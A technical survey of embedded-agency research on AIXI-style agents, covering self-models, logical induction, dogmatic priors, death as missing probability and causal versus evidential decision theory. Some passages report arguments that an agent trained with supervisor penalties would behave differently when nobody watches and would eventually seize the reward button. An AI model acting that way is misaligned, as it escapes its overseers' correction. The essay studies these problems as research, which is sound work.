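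To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent can suppose first that its own program outputs "raise the left hand" when given "red room" as input, then that it outputs "raise the right hand". If the hypothesis describes a different physical world in each case, then something in that world is running the agent's program on a view of a red room, so the hypothesis predicts that view. The agent can ignore a universe that never runs its program.

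This replaces the fixed rule that Bensinger objected to, under which AIXI's experiences are the outputs of an environment program. In a universe where an anvil crushes the computer, nothing runs the agent's program afterwards, so the agent has no later percepts to expect. The number of copies makes no difference, because the test is only whether the program runs. Kosoy considers this an advantage, since it is hard to say whether a computer that does every calculation twice to catch errors contains one copy of a program or two.

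The theory also allows for an agent that is smaller than its world, by using sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. Suppose an agent has a correct hypothesis about every second bit of a sequence but no idea about the others. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to the other bits too, and if these are wrong, it may fail to learn even the pattern it had right. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave those probabilities unspecified. It chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward, so it prefers an action whose expected reward could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 over one whose expected reward could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9.

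In this theory, the agent must know its own source code before it can locate itself, so the first kind of self-model is a condition for the third. Wyeth finds the infra-Bayesian programme more promising the more he looks into it. He describes its approach as inventing algorithms with provably good properties, but suspects that we may not learn much from it about a superintelligence that could have tinkered further than the theorists.

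### Beliefs about calculations one has not finished

In 2016, a year after Soares described the lack of a theory of logical uncertainty, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published one, called logical induction. It is an algorithm that an ordinary computer can run, and it works like a betting market. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1, which serve as probabilities, for sentences such as "program 17 outputs 'left'". Simple programs act as traders, buying and selling shares that pay 1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

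If a fast program can spot a pattern in the results of much longer calculations, a trader can profit from that pattern until the prices reflect it. The algorithm can therefore learn good probabilities for calculations long before it could finish them. Soares's time-limited predictor could not do this, because it could only consider programs it had time to run.

The algorithm's own future probabilities are also results of a calculation, so it can assign probabilities today to sentences about them. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to give a sentence a probability of 0.8 or 0.4 next year. Its probability for that sentence today should then be about 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the algorithm's current probabilities agree with the ones it expects to assign later.

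Such a reasoner can also handle sentences that seem to make self-prediction impossible. Take the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 0.7", with a new version each day. If the price were clearly below 0.7, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying. If it were clearly above, they would profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 0.7 and stays so close that no fast trader can predict which side it will be on. A reflective oracle similarly randomises when queried about a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, but logical induction needs no oracle.

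An agent that used logical induction could give a probability to its own choice tomorrow without working out that choice. However, the guarantees concern the long run and don't limit how bad the probabilities may be on a particular day. The method is also slow. Wyeth remarks that the best current proposals of this kind beat every polynomial-time method but take exponential time. Logical induction also supplies only beliefs, so an agent would still need a rule for acting on them.

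### Damage that faster hardware would not prevent

Wyeth thinks the critics have set a very high standard. A complete theory of limited agents inside the world would have to specify something like the best program for every physical machine, which would come close to a design for superintelligence. He studies how an agent inside the world should act if it has unlimited computing power, which he hopes is an easier question.

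Wyeth's reason is that some problems of embeddedness don't seem to come from limited computation. For example, the environment can corrupt an agent's code through side channels, which are connections between the computer and the world other than its official inputs and outputs. A faster processor in the irradiated room would be exposed to the same radiation. Conversely, a slow computer behind thick lead would be safe from radiation but still unable to simulate the building around it. Wyeth suspects that some questions about what an agent can infer from its own actions, or from being one observer among many, also don't depend on computing limits.

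Kosoy makes a similar division. She thinks researchers can begin to study self-improvement and uncertainty about calculations without her physicalist theory, using an infra-Bayesian agent that has a computer to experiment with. The physicalist theory is for questions about where the agent is in the universe and which universes it should consider likely.

Wyeth acknowledges a drawback to separating the problems. Any agent inside a universe with limited computing power has limited computing power itself, so a theory of embedded agents with unlimited computing power risks being a "theory of nothing". One could read the theory as a description of what happens as computing power grows, but the result may depend on whose power grows fastest. A robot whose computer improves faster than everything around it may come to predict its rivals easily, but rivals that improve at the same rate stay as hard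 to predict as before.

Assuming unlimited computation also removes some questions from the theory. Wyeth and Hutter call this assumption the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly makes itself more capable. A robot with a slow processor has to consider whether it would still pursue the same goals after an upgrade, but an agent that can already finish every calculation it needs has no reason to want a faster processor, so the theory can leave out how it would make that judgment.

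## First point of dispute: whether the lesson can come before an irreversible mistake

Hardened AIXI, Self-AIXI and agents with reflective oracles can all learn something about themselves if they run for long enough. But the theorems about them mostly describe what happens as the history grows without limit, and a robot could crush its own computer in its second week. Theorists who agree about what an agent could learn may therefore still disagree about whether it would learn it in time to avoid such a mistake.

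### What an agent learns about the actions it avoids

AIXI's predictions converge only on-policy, so it learns how much reward its own behaviour will bring but may never learn what the alternatives would have brought. As a result, AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in some computable environments, where its expected reward never approaches the best available. Laurent Orseau proved this result, as Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

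An agent that never drops an anvil on its computer doesn't need to know exactly what would happen if it did. But this ignorance can be fatal if the agent's prior makes dropping the anvil look worthwhile, because the agent can observe the true result only by doing it.

Leike and Hutter mention one class of environments in which a Bayesian agent approaches the best possible value from any history. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and the agent can always get back to any situation it has left. The agent also has to look further and further ahead as time passes. Because it can always get back, the agent can recover from any mistake it makes while learning. An environment that can destroy the agent doesn't belong to this class.

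Adding exploration doesn't solve the problem either. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp sometimes explores deliberately, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every environment in AIXI's class. But Leike and Hutter point out that it has to explore even when it expects the actions to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. The guarantee also compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. If a robot crushes its computer on the first day and no later action can bring it reward, it still meets this standard, because it can't do any better from then on. The guarantees for Kim and Lee's exploring agents have the same weakness.

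### How a prior can prevent a test

Whether AIXI tries a dangerous action depends on its prior, which depends on the choice of universal machine. This machine is in effect the programming language that determines how long each program is. For pure prediction, the choice matters little because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that there is no such guarantee for AIXI's actions.

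Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and a small threshold $\varepsilon$, and construct an environment $\nu$ as follows:

1. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$.
2. After the agent's first departure from $\pi$, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.

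The new prior gives $\nu$ a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. Every environment in AIXI's class still has positive weight, so the new prior is also universal.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weights after rescaling are 10/11 for $\nu$ and 1/11 for $\xi$. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows $\pi$, so the weights don't change. Suppose the agent expects a value of 0.3 from continuing with $\pi$. A departure is worth 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent therefore stays with $\pi$, even if a departure would in fact bring the maximum reward at every later step. It departs only if the value it expects from $\pi$ falls to 1/11 or less.

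The policy can be worse than random guessing. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets every third bit right averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing averages 1/2. A dogmatic AIXI can follow the worse policy forever. An agent that maximizes only the next reward would abandon it, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

Leike and Hutter consider the machine behind this prior unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a natural machine to run the old machine's programs with little extra code wouldn't exclude this one, since it needs only a few more bits for each program.

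They also construct an indifference prior for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps, say 1,000. The prior is based on a universal machine whose programs each start with 1,000 extra bits, one for each step, that determine whether the machine reverses the agent's action. Because the prior averages over all patterns of reversal, no action looks better than any other during those steps. Every policy then maximises expected reward, including one that begins by dropping the anvil.

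### Beliefs about oneself that nobody tests

Leike and Hutter don't discuss self-models, so the following is an inference from their result. Suppose the agent has a dogmatic prior for a policy $\pi$ of keeping engineers away from its processor. Harmless tampering could teach the agent how its hardware affects its actions, but the agent will avoid the tampering if it can. As long as it does, its belief that any contact with the processor leads to hell keeps its original weight.

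Experience is a poor way to correct an agent's mistaken beliefs about what can harm it. An agent that is too afraid of damage never gathers the evidence that would reassure it, and one that wrongly believes nothing can harm it may well test that belief but may not survive to use the result.

A dogma could also keep an agent safe. If $\pi$ avoids anvils, a dogmatic agent will avoid them too, even if it doesn't know what an anvil would do to it. But whoever writes $\pi$ has to know the dangers in advance.

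### Death as missing probability

Martin and colleagues use the missing probability in an environment's predictions to define death. The agent dies if no percept arrives, and the chance of this is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

A policy chooses an action in response to the latest percept, so if no percept arrives, the interaction stops. For example, a robot might work beside a faulty press. Each day it has a 0.6 chance of a reward of 1 and a 0.3 chance of a reward of 0. The remaining 0.1 is the chance that the press destroys it.

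Martin and colleagues prove that every policy keeps the same value if one replaces the missing probability with an extra percept that carries a reward of 0 and then repeats forever. They conclude that an agent doesn't need to represent death explicitly to take it into account.

Learning about the risk is harder. Suppose the robot initially gives a weight of 0.9 to the true, risky environment and 0.1 to a safe one in which the two percept probabilities are scaled up to 2/3 and 1/3. Each day the robot survives, the odds it assigns to the risky environment fall by a tenth.

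| Days survived | Chance of surviving this long | Weight of the risky environment | Robot's estimate of the next day's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.90 | 9.0% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.76 | 7.6% |
| 21 | 11% | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.4% |

The true risk is 10% throughout, but the robot's reasoning is sound. If nine in ten such robots really worked beside faulty presses, only about 4% of those still working after fifty days would be in danger. Only the robot's own death would count in favour of the risky environment, and the robot can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. They prove that, in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on its actual path converges to zero, whatever the true chance is.

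The estimate can stay high for actions that AIXI never takes. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff, which is certain death. AIXI's prior keeps it from jumping, and the safe action provides no evidence about the cliff, so its belief that the cliff is deadly keeps its original weight. They summarise the result as AIXI learning that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

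### When the reward scale makes death attractive

Adding the same number to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged. Martin and colleagues show that it can change them when probability is missing, because death always counts as 0. Suppose a robot can work for a reward of 0.4 at every step or take an action that certainly kills it. It works, because 0.4 is more than 0. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, working is worth −0.6 and dying is still worth 0, so the robot kills itself.

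They prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, and seeks certain death whenever it can if all rewards are negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was able to, rather than make itself more intelligent. They add that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

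The reversal depends on treating missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next. They study calculating expected utility with the Choquet integral, which in effect assumes the worst possible continuation wherever the agent is ignorant. With rewards from 0 to 1, the worst continuation is worth 0, as before. With rewards from −1 to 0, it is worth −1, so the robot would prefer working at −0.6. On this reading, shifting the rewards doesn't change what the robot does.

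### Whether expecting an end is a self-model

An agent that expects its percepts to end, and plans accordingly, has some of what the fourth kind of self-model requires, since it allows for its policy being cut short. However, the expectation is more about the percepts than the agent. Meulemans and colleagues interpret missing probability as a positive chance that a sequence stops at that point, so a cut cable, a crushed processor and the end of the universe would all be represented in the same way.

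Expecting its percepts to end protects an agent only if it links that end to the actions that would cause it. A robot that believes its percepts have a 1% chance of ending each day, whatever it does, has no reason to avoid anvils. To avoid them, it needs a hypothesis in which damage to one particular machine ends its percepts or stops its commands from working. That is close to locating itself in the environment, though it doesn't need to believe that the machine does its thinking. Expecting its percepts to end also doesn't protect a robot from a technician who is about to replace its program, because the percepts will continue.

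### Teaching with penalties

An agent can't learn from its own destruction, but its designers might teach it to avoid actions that lead to it. In Bensinger's dialogue, AIXI's fictional defender Xia proposes that a supervisor reduce AIXI's reward a little as it lifts the anvil, and reward it for each step away from the rim of a volcano. AIXI would then learn to avoid such dangers without understanding death.

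Bensinger replies that some dangers come without warning. A robot that never needs to climb can learn to avoid every cliff, but one that rescues mountaineers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal. It can't identify that movement from a general fear of cliffs.

Xia answers that generalising is the main strength of Solomonoff's method. If AIXI has met eight deadly things that hurt more as they came closer, it should predict that a ninth will too. Bensinger has three objections.

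The first problem is that AIXI would learn only what its supervisors consider deadly. If they miss a danger because it is too strange, AIXI may correctly predict that no penalty will follow and carry on.

Small penalties may also be too weak to outweigh the chance of a large reward. Suppose AIXI expects a value of 0.6 from ordinary life and gives a 10% chance to a reward of 1 forever at the bottom of the cliff. Otherwise, it expects a penalty and then life as before. If the penalty lowers the value by 0.02, jumping is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.58, or about 0.62, so AIXI jumps. A penalty of 0.05 would stop it. If the chance of the great reward were 50%, the penalty would have to be more than 0.4, two thirds of the value AIXI expects from ordinary life. Bensinger thinks a penalty might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and worries that avoiding it would then dominate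 everything else AIXI does.

Finally, AIXI would notice that penalties come when a person's hand is near the button. It would suspect that the cliff is harmless when nobody is watching, and a good Bayesian would test this when it got the chance. AIXI could then approach the edge without penalty, which would seem to confirm the suspicion.

Rewarding AIXI for improving its own hardware raises the same difficulty. It would learn which changes please its supervisors, but not which ones make it more capable. According to Bensinger, it would also eventually learn that the best policy is to seize the button.

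### Planting the fear directly

Xia also suggests changing the agent's beliefs, for example by deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after clear signs of imminent destruction. Bensinger asks how anyone would write down those signs. The programmers might have to list every sequence of images a camera could record just before something crushes it.

Another proposal is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. Bensinger predicts that this false belief would cause other problems. The fear might spread to harmless things, or AIXI might test the belief on something mild and conclude that the hell was only a place its makers had once put it in.

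The dogmatic prior shows that a fear can avoid both problems. The environment $\nu$ differs from the ordinary mixture only after forbidden actions, so the fear doesn't spread to permitted ones, and the agent never tests it as long as obeying is rewarding enough. But Leike and Hutter built this belief into the prior, whereas a period in a simulated hell might leave AIXI with a quite different one. The programmers would also still have to specify the forbidden actions.

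### Pain

Pain also protected the people in Hutter's comparison, who believed in immaterial souls. One reader of Wyeth's account asked what would protect AIXI instead, and added that believing in souls could be dangerous. Early Christianity had to make suicide a sin because dying straight after baptism seemed like a quick way into heaven.

Wyeth answers that designers could lower AIXI's reward whenever it risks damaging its body. They would only have to connect sensors in the robot to the reward signal, without explaining to AIXI what its body is. AIXI would receive the equivalent of pain long before it learned what the pain meant, and would learn to avoid the causes as its model of the world improved. As for heaven, AIXI treats the end of its percepts as a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth isn't sure that AIXI would expect the destruction of its body to end its percepts, but thinks it would under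 some conditions.

Pain from sensors avoids one of Bensinger's objections, because a pressure sensor works whether or not anyone is watching. But this pain doesn't help with dangers the sensors miss, such as radiation or a sudden fall. The result on reward scales also suggests that pain should reduce a positive reward rather than make the total negative. If a damaged robot expects −0.2 per step for the rest of its life, and treats the end of its percepts as worth 0, it has a reason to destroy itself. With 0.5 added to every reward, it would expect 0.3 per step and have a reason to keep itself running.

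Another reader questioned what the critics ask of AIXI by pointing to people born unable to feel pain. Some of these people have blinded themselves by poking their eyes, died after jumping off roofs to impress friends, or walked on injured feet until infection led to amputation. They have human brains and can learn everything other people know about bodies. The reader concluded that people apparently don't manage to protect themselves without anything like pain, so critics can't cite human success as a reason to demand this of an agent.

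If someone who knows that his body is fragile can still destroy it, the right belief isn't enough for self-protection, which is a problem for Bensinger as well as for Hutter. Wyeth replied that neither he nor Hutter had been thinking of people who feel no pain, and that building in something like pain seems wise. He also expects that a sufficiently intelligent agent with a single goal wouldn't injure itself in these ways, even without pain sensors. A reward maximiser would have no reason to hurt itself to impress friends, but it would still have to learn that an untreated sore can lead to the loss of a leg.

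### Supervised tampering

Another of Xia's proposals is for engineers to make small, safe changes to AIXI's hardware before releasing it. They might put a magnet near one fuse and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. Wyeth expects similar tampering to teach hardened AIXI to protect its computer. Engineers would also give it data about the outside world, since the same physics explains both the world and the tampering.

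Wyeth says the argument is well supported only for a very good approximation of AIXI. He expects a real system to need guidance early on, and probably other techniques. Engineers would have to protect the agent's hardware until the agent knew enough to protect it itself.

Bensinger objects that an agent may learn nothing from tampering with its memory, because it may forget that the tampering happened. This objection also applies to hardened AIXI, since it reconstructs its choices from stored percepts. Bensinger also doubts that an agent would extrapolate from small damage to total destruction. Some people believe that partial brain damage impairs the mind but that death sets it free, and AIXI might reach a similar conclusion.

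Another drawback of safe tampering is that the engineers repair whatever they disturb, so every example the agent sees ends in recovery. This fits Bensinger's point that all of AIXI's past punishments have eventually stopped. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast but, however bad the injuries, won't conclude that the next attempt will end the universe. To learn that damage can be permanent, the agent would probably have to watch other machines that nobody repaired and infer that the same could happen to the machine that carries out its commands.

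### What would decide the point

Even a small probability that dropping an anvil would end all future reward can be enough to deter an agent. Suppose it expects a value of 0.6 from ordinary life and 0.61 if it drops the anvil and survives. It will leave the anvil alone if it assigns a probability above about 1.6% to losing all future reward. If the evidence doesn't favour either hypothesis, a fatal hypothesis five bits longer than its harmless rival gets a probability of about 3%, which is enough, while one ten bits longer gets about 0.1%, which is too little.

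The dispute may therefore depend on a few bits, and changing the universal machine can easily shift the balance by that much. To answer the question mathematically, one would need to choose a machine on principled grounds, then prove how much weight the fatal hypothesis has after a given course of training.

Experiments could use computable approximations of AIXI in a simulated world where the agent's computer is an object that other things can damage. One group would train with a supervisor's penalties, another with pain sensors, another with reversible tampering, and the last with no preparation. Each agent would then face a new kind of fatal danger once, with nobody watching. Bensinger's argument implies that agents trained by a supervisor will often fail this test, while Wyeth's implies that a good approximation of hardened AIXI will pass after reversible tampering. Passing would be strong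 evidence that an agent can learn the lesson before an irreversible mistake. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the agents might be poor approximations of AIXI.

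## Second point of dispute: whether an agent that predicts itself can still choose well

An agent that learns to predict its own actions before anything irreversible happens may still choose badly, because its predictions become part of the calculation that picks its next action. AIXI avoids this problem by assigning no probabilities to its actions. Joint AIXI, Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI do assign them, and researchers disagree about how an agent should use these probabilities while deciding.

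### How an action becomes evidence

Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, and two hypotheses that it considers equally likely. Under the first, it takes A with probability 0.9 and every action gives a reward of 1. Under the second, it takes A with probability 0.1 and every action gives a reward of 0. The choice of action does not affect the reward under either hypothesis.

AIXI considers only the two payment rules, so it values both actions at 0.5. An agent with one mixture over whole histories, such as joint AIXI, also updates on the action it is considering:

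| | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before acting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the agent takes A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward for any action | 1 | 0 |
| Weight given that it takes A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight given that it takes B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The joint agent values A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, so it takes A. This does no harm if A is free. If A carried a fee of 0.2, the joint agent would still take it, valuing A at 0.7 and B at 0.1, while AIXI would take B, valuing A at 0.3 and B at 0.5. The joint agent would lose 0.2 for no gain, because both actions earn the same reward before the fee.

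The joint agent goes wrong because neither hypothesis describes how it chooses. It always takes whichever action has the higher estimate, which is A whether or not the world is generous, so its choice of A is not evidence about rewards. The first reward would correct the mistake. But if A were free and the first reward came only after ten cycles, the agent would take A ten times and raise the odds of the generous world to $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one.

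### Causal and evidential decision theory

Philosophers have argued about this use of evidence for decades. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the two main positions into a form that fits reinforcement learning. They add a hidden state $s$, a fact that the agent can't observe directly and that may influence both its action $a$ and its percept $e$. Evidential decision theory predicts the percept with

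$$P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a),$$

and causal decision theory predicts it with

$$P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the agent treats its action as an outside intervention, which has effects but no causes. The formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden state. In the example above, the hidden state is which hypothesis is true. When considering A, the evidential agent gives the generous world a weight of 0.9, and the causal agent gives it 0.5.

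In Newcomb's problem, an agent does better if it treats its action as evidence of what was predicted. An opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing, and a transparent box holds \$1,000. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent expects \$990,000 from one box and \$11,000 from both, so it takes one. A causal agent that thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty expects \$500,000 from one box and \$501,000 from both, so it takes both and usually gets only \$1,000.

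Everitt and colleagues point out that the predictor needn't be much better than chance when the stakes are high. With these amounts, evidential decision theory favors taking one box if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. They compare the predictor to an employer judging whether an employee is trustworthy, and note that someone with an AI's source code could predict the AI much better than an employer can predict an employee.

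The second problem involves a parasite that makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. Suppose half of all agents have it, 80% of the infected would pet a kitten, and 20% of the healthy would. Petting gives a reward of 1 and the illness gives −10. An evidential agent expects 1 − 8 = −7 from petting the kitten and −2 from not petting it, so it doesn't pet it. A causal agent expects −4 and −5, so it does. The causal agent does better here, since petting doesn't infect anyone.

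In both problems the action is correlated with something it doesn't cause. The problems differ in whether that correlation still holds when the agent chooses by calculation. A predictor that studies how an agent decides will also foresee a decision to take one box for evidential reasons, so the correlation holds. The statistics about kittens come from agents that followed their feelings, so an agent that decides by calculation not to pet the kitten is no more likely to be healthy.

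An agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself faces a problem similar to the one with the predictor. It can't change how it chooses without the copy changing in the same way, so treating its own choice as evidence about the copy's gives the right answer. Everitt and colleagues add that their causal graphs can't express this link because it is logical rather than causal. They judge a decision theory by how much utility it obtains, and conclude that neither of the two theories is the final answer.

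### Who decides what is hidden

A causal agent needs to distinguish uncertainty about the hidden state from its other uncertainty. Suppose a programmer merges the two hypotheses about A and B into one that gives every history the same probability as before. The merged hypothesis has no hidden state, and in it A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The causal agent now treats these probabilities as effects of its actions, so its value for A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which is the value the evidential agent had already assigned to A before the merge.

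Everitt and colleagues let the modeller decide what belongs in the hidden state and say that finding a general rule is an open question. This is awkward for a universal learner, which has to find its hypotheses without a modeller. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential formula for their agents, partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation and partly because existing machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. Wyeth and Hutter mention a compromise, a mixture that discards each joint hypothesis's action probabilities. It seems to give some weight to both theories, but it updates those weights by causal standards.

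### Decisions in sequence

Evidential decision theory has two versions when an agent acts repeatedly. An action-evidential agent updates only on its next action, while a policy-evidential agent updates on everything it would do for the rest of its life, even in situations that may never arise. Causal decision theory has only one version, because future interventions provide no evidence. All three agents treat their past actions as evidence about the hidden state.

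Everitt and colleagues programmed the three agents and ran them on five problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes both |
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, takes one | Doesn't sign, takes one | Signs, takes one |
| Newcomb with a chance to look inside | Doesn't look, takes one | Doesn't look, takes one | Doesn't care, takes both |
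| Kitten | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Pets it |
| Kitten, with a doctor available | Sees the doctor, leaves it alone | Skips the doctor, leaves it alone | Sees the doctor, pets it |

The contract costs \$300,000 and binds the agent to pay \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent buys the contract if it can do so before the prediction, because the contract makes taking one box the better choice and so causes the predictor to fill the box. The evidential agents refuse to look inside the box because they know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

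In the last problem, a doctor can find and remove the parasite for a fee. The policy-evidential agent would leave a kitten alone if it met one. It takes this as a sign of good health and skips the appointment, even though it may never meet a kitten.

Joint AIXI is action-evidential and plans all its later actions. Wyeth and Hutter call this somewhat short-sighted, because the agent doesn't count its intended later actions as evidence. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* explains that Self-AIXI is a one-step causal agent if it keeps its old policy weights while considering an action, and a one-step evidential agent if it updates them first. Self-reflective AIXI is evidential and plans one step ahead.

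### Sink or swim

One-step planning leads to a different mistake, which Wyeth illustrates with an example from a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose that staying out of the water is worth 0.5, jumping in and swimming is worth 1, and jumping in and sinking is worth 0. The agent gives itself a 0.4 chance of swimming if it jumps. A one-step planner relies on that forecast for everything after the jump, so it values jumping at 0.4 and stays out. If it did jump, it would swim, because it would then be choosing between 1 and 0.

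Like the agent that never left the steady room, this one never gets the evidence that would correct it. If all the policies it considers are equally likely to stay ashore, staying leaves its estimate of its chance of swimming at 0.4. But suppose a policy that swims would jump on half of all mornings, and a policy that sinks would jump on a tenth of them. A causal agent still values jumping at 0.4, so it stays ashore, and its estimate falls to 0.27. Each further morning ashore lowers the estimate again. An evidential agent with the same initial beliefs would treat jumping as evidence that it is a swimmer, value jumping at 0.77 and jump.

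The evidential agent is lucky here that its beliefs associate jumping with swimming. If they associated jumping with recklessness, considering the jump would lower its estimate.

### Planning every step

A full planner, which assumes the best action at every later step, plans to jump and then to swim, so it values jumping at 1 and crosses. This assumption works only while the agent stays in control. Suppose that the cold water interferes with the agent's circuits and makes it sink 60% of the time, whatever it intended:

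| | The agent keeps control | The water takes over 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | Jumps and gets 1 | Jumps and gets 0.4 on average |
| One-step planner that predicts a 0.4 chance of swimming | Stays and gets 0.5 | Stays and gets 0.5 |

The one-step planner's pessimistic forecast of its own actions is groundless in the first column but accurate in the second, and from the shore it may have no way to tell which case it is in. The full planner ignores the forecast even when it is accurate. Wyeth concludes that some tradeoff seems inherent. An agent built to trust its later choices would cross, but it could not reason about anything that takes those choices away.

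Hardened AIXI partly avoids the tradeoff. It plans every step and never doubts that it will choose to swim, but it can learn that choosing to swim sometimes leads to sinking. It too may stay ashore and miss the crossing if its prior makes interference seem likely, because it would never test that belief. But only a belief about the water can keep it ashore in this way, not one about its own character.

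A two-step planner, which falls in between, would cross because its plan covers both the jump and the swim. If the crossing needed a third decision, such as climbing out instead of letting go, the planner would stay ashore because of the same doubt about that decision. Meulemans and colleagues prove that planners of this kind approach full planning under additional assumptions. The intuition is that the self-model learns to predict two-step planning, so planning two more steps on top of that amounts to planning four, and so on. The extra assumptions matter because the self-model learns from what the agent does, and an agent that never jumps produces no data about swimming.

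Faulty hardware can accidentally help. Wyeth argues that if a fault always leaves at least a small fixed chance of every action, self-reflective AIXI's estimates converge to the true values, with the effects of the fault included. Such a fault eventually makes the agent take even the actions it would not choose. But self-reflective AIXI handles some faults worse than hardened AIXI does. If a fault always swaps two actions, self-reflective AIXI selects the one it wants and gets the other, while hardened AIXI learns to compensate by selecting the other. Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory only has to identify the action an agent wants when it has control.

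### The self-trust theorem

In 2025 Wyeth tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI does nearly as well as a full planner if it trusts itself enough. He wanted to replace the assumption that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy, which he considers inscrutable and close to assuming the conclusion. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, which must be deterministic, $\pi$ the agent's actual policy, and $\mu^{\pi}(h)$ the probability of the history $h$ when the two interact. The agent has self-trust of degree $1-\delta$ if its mixture $\rho$ satisfies

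$$\rho(h) \ge (1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi}(h)$$

for every history. The theorem claims that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ small enough that $\pi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value.

An agent that predicts itself accurately could plausibly choose well. If it correctly predicts its later behaviour after every possible history, and always takes the best action given that behaviour, then changing a single action cannot improve its policy. With discounted rewards, such a policy is optimal. Wyeth expected an agent with nearly perfect self-knowledge to be nearly optimal.

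He later added a note that the theorem is "currently broken". The proof relies on a lemma that the agent never badly underestimates an action. The argument for this lemma replaces the value of the agent's later behaviour with the value of the best later actions. But the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, and its estimates for off-policy actions can be too low. If it underestimates the best action in this way, it won't take that action, and the replacement is invalid.

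A version of sink or swim shows how this can happen. The agent gives 99.9% of its weight to the true hypothesis, that it stays ashore but would swim if it were in the water. The other 0.1% goes to a hypothesis that it jumps half the time and then swims only 10% of the time. The agent never jumps under the true hypothesis, so that hypothesis gets zero weight when the agent evaluates jumping. This leaves only the other hypothesis, under which jumping is worth 0.1. The agent therefore stays ashore, as the true hypothesis predicts, and gets 0.5 instead of 1. It would do the same if it gave the true hypothesis 99.9999% of its weight.

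A causal agent would keep the old weights while it considered the jump. It would value jumping at about 0.999 and jump, so a belief that it stays ashore would be false. But a longer crossing can keep this agent ashore too. Suppose that after jumping it may turn back, which is worth 0.3, or swim on and then either climb out or drown. Once it has jumped, it counts the jump as evidence because the jump is now a past action, and only the pessimistic hypothesis remains. If that hypothesis gives a 10% chance of climbing out, the agent turns back. Knowing this, it values the jump at 0.3 and stays ashore.

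Even a repaired theorem would require the agent's self-trust to last. Self-reflective AIXI chooses at random between equally good actions, and a rival hypothesis may happen to predict those choices exactly. After ten two-way ties, the odds in favor of such a rival have grown by a factor of 1,024, enough to turn odds of 999 to 1 against it into roughly even odds. Any particular rival is very unlikely to do this, but the possibility is why Wyeth assumed a single best action at each step for the part of the theorem that covers all later times.

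Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated. He thinks a repair may be possible with cooperative oracles, which are reflective oracles chosen to favour cooperation, but his post contains no repaired proof.

### An agent that knows what it will do

An agent that works out its next action by reading its own source code has an extreme form of self-trust. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill to show why this could be a problem. To value the ten, an evidential agent calculates the probability that it will take the ten and receive the money, then divides this by the probability that it will take the ten. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, the second probability is zero and the division is undefined.

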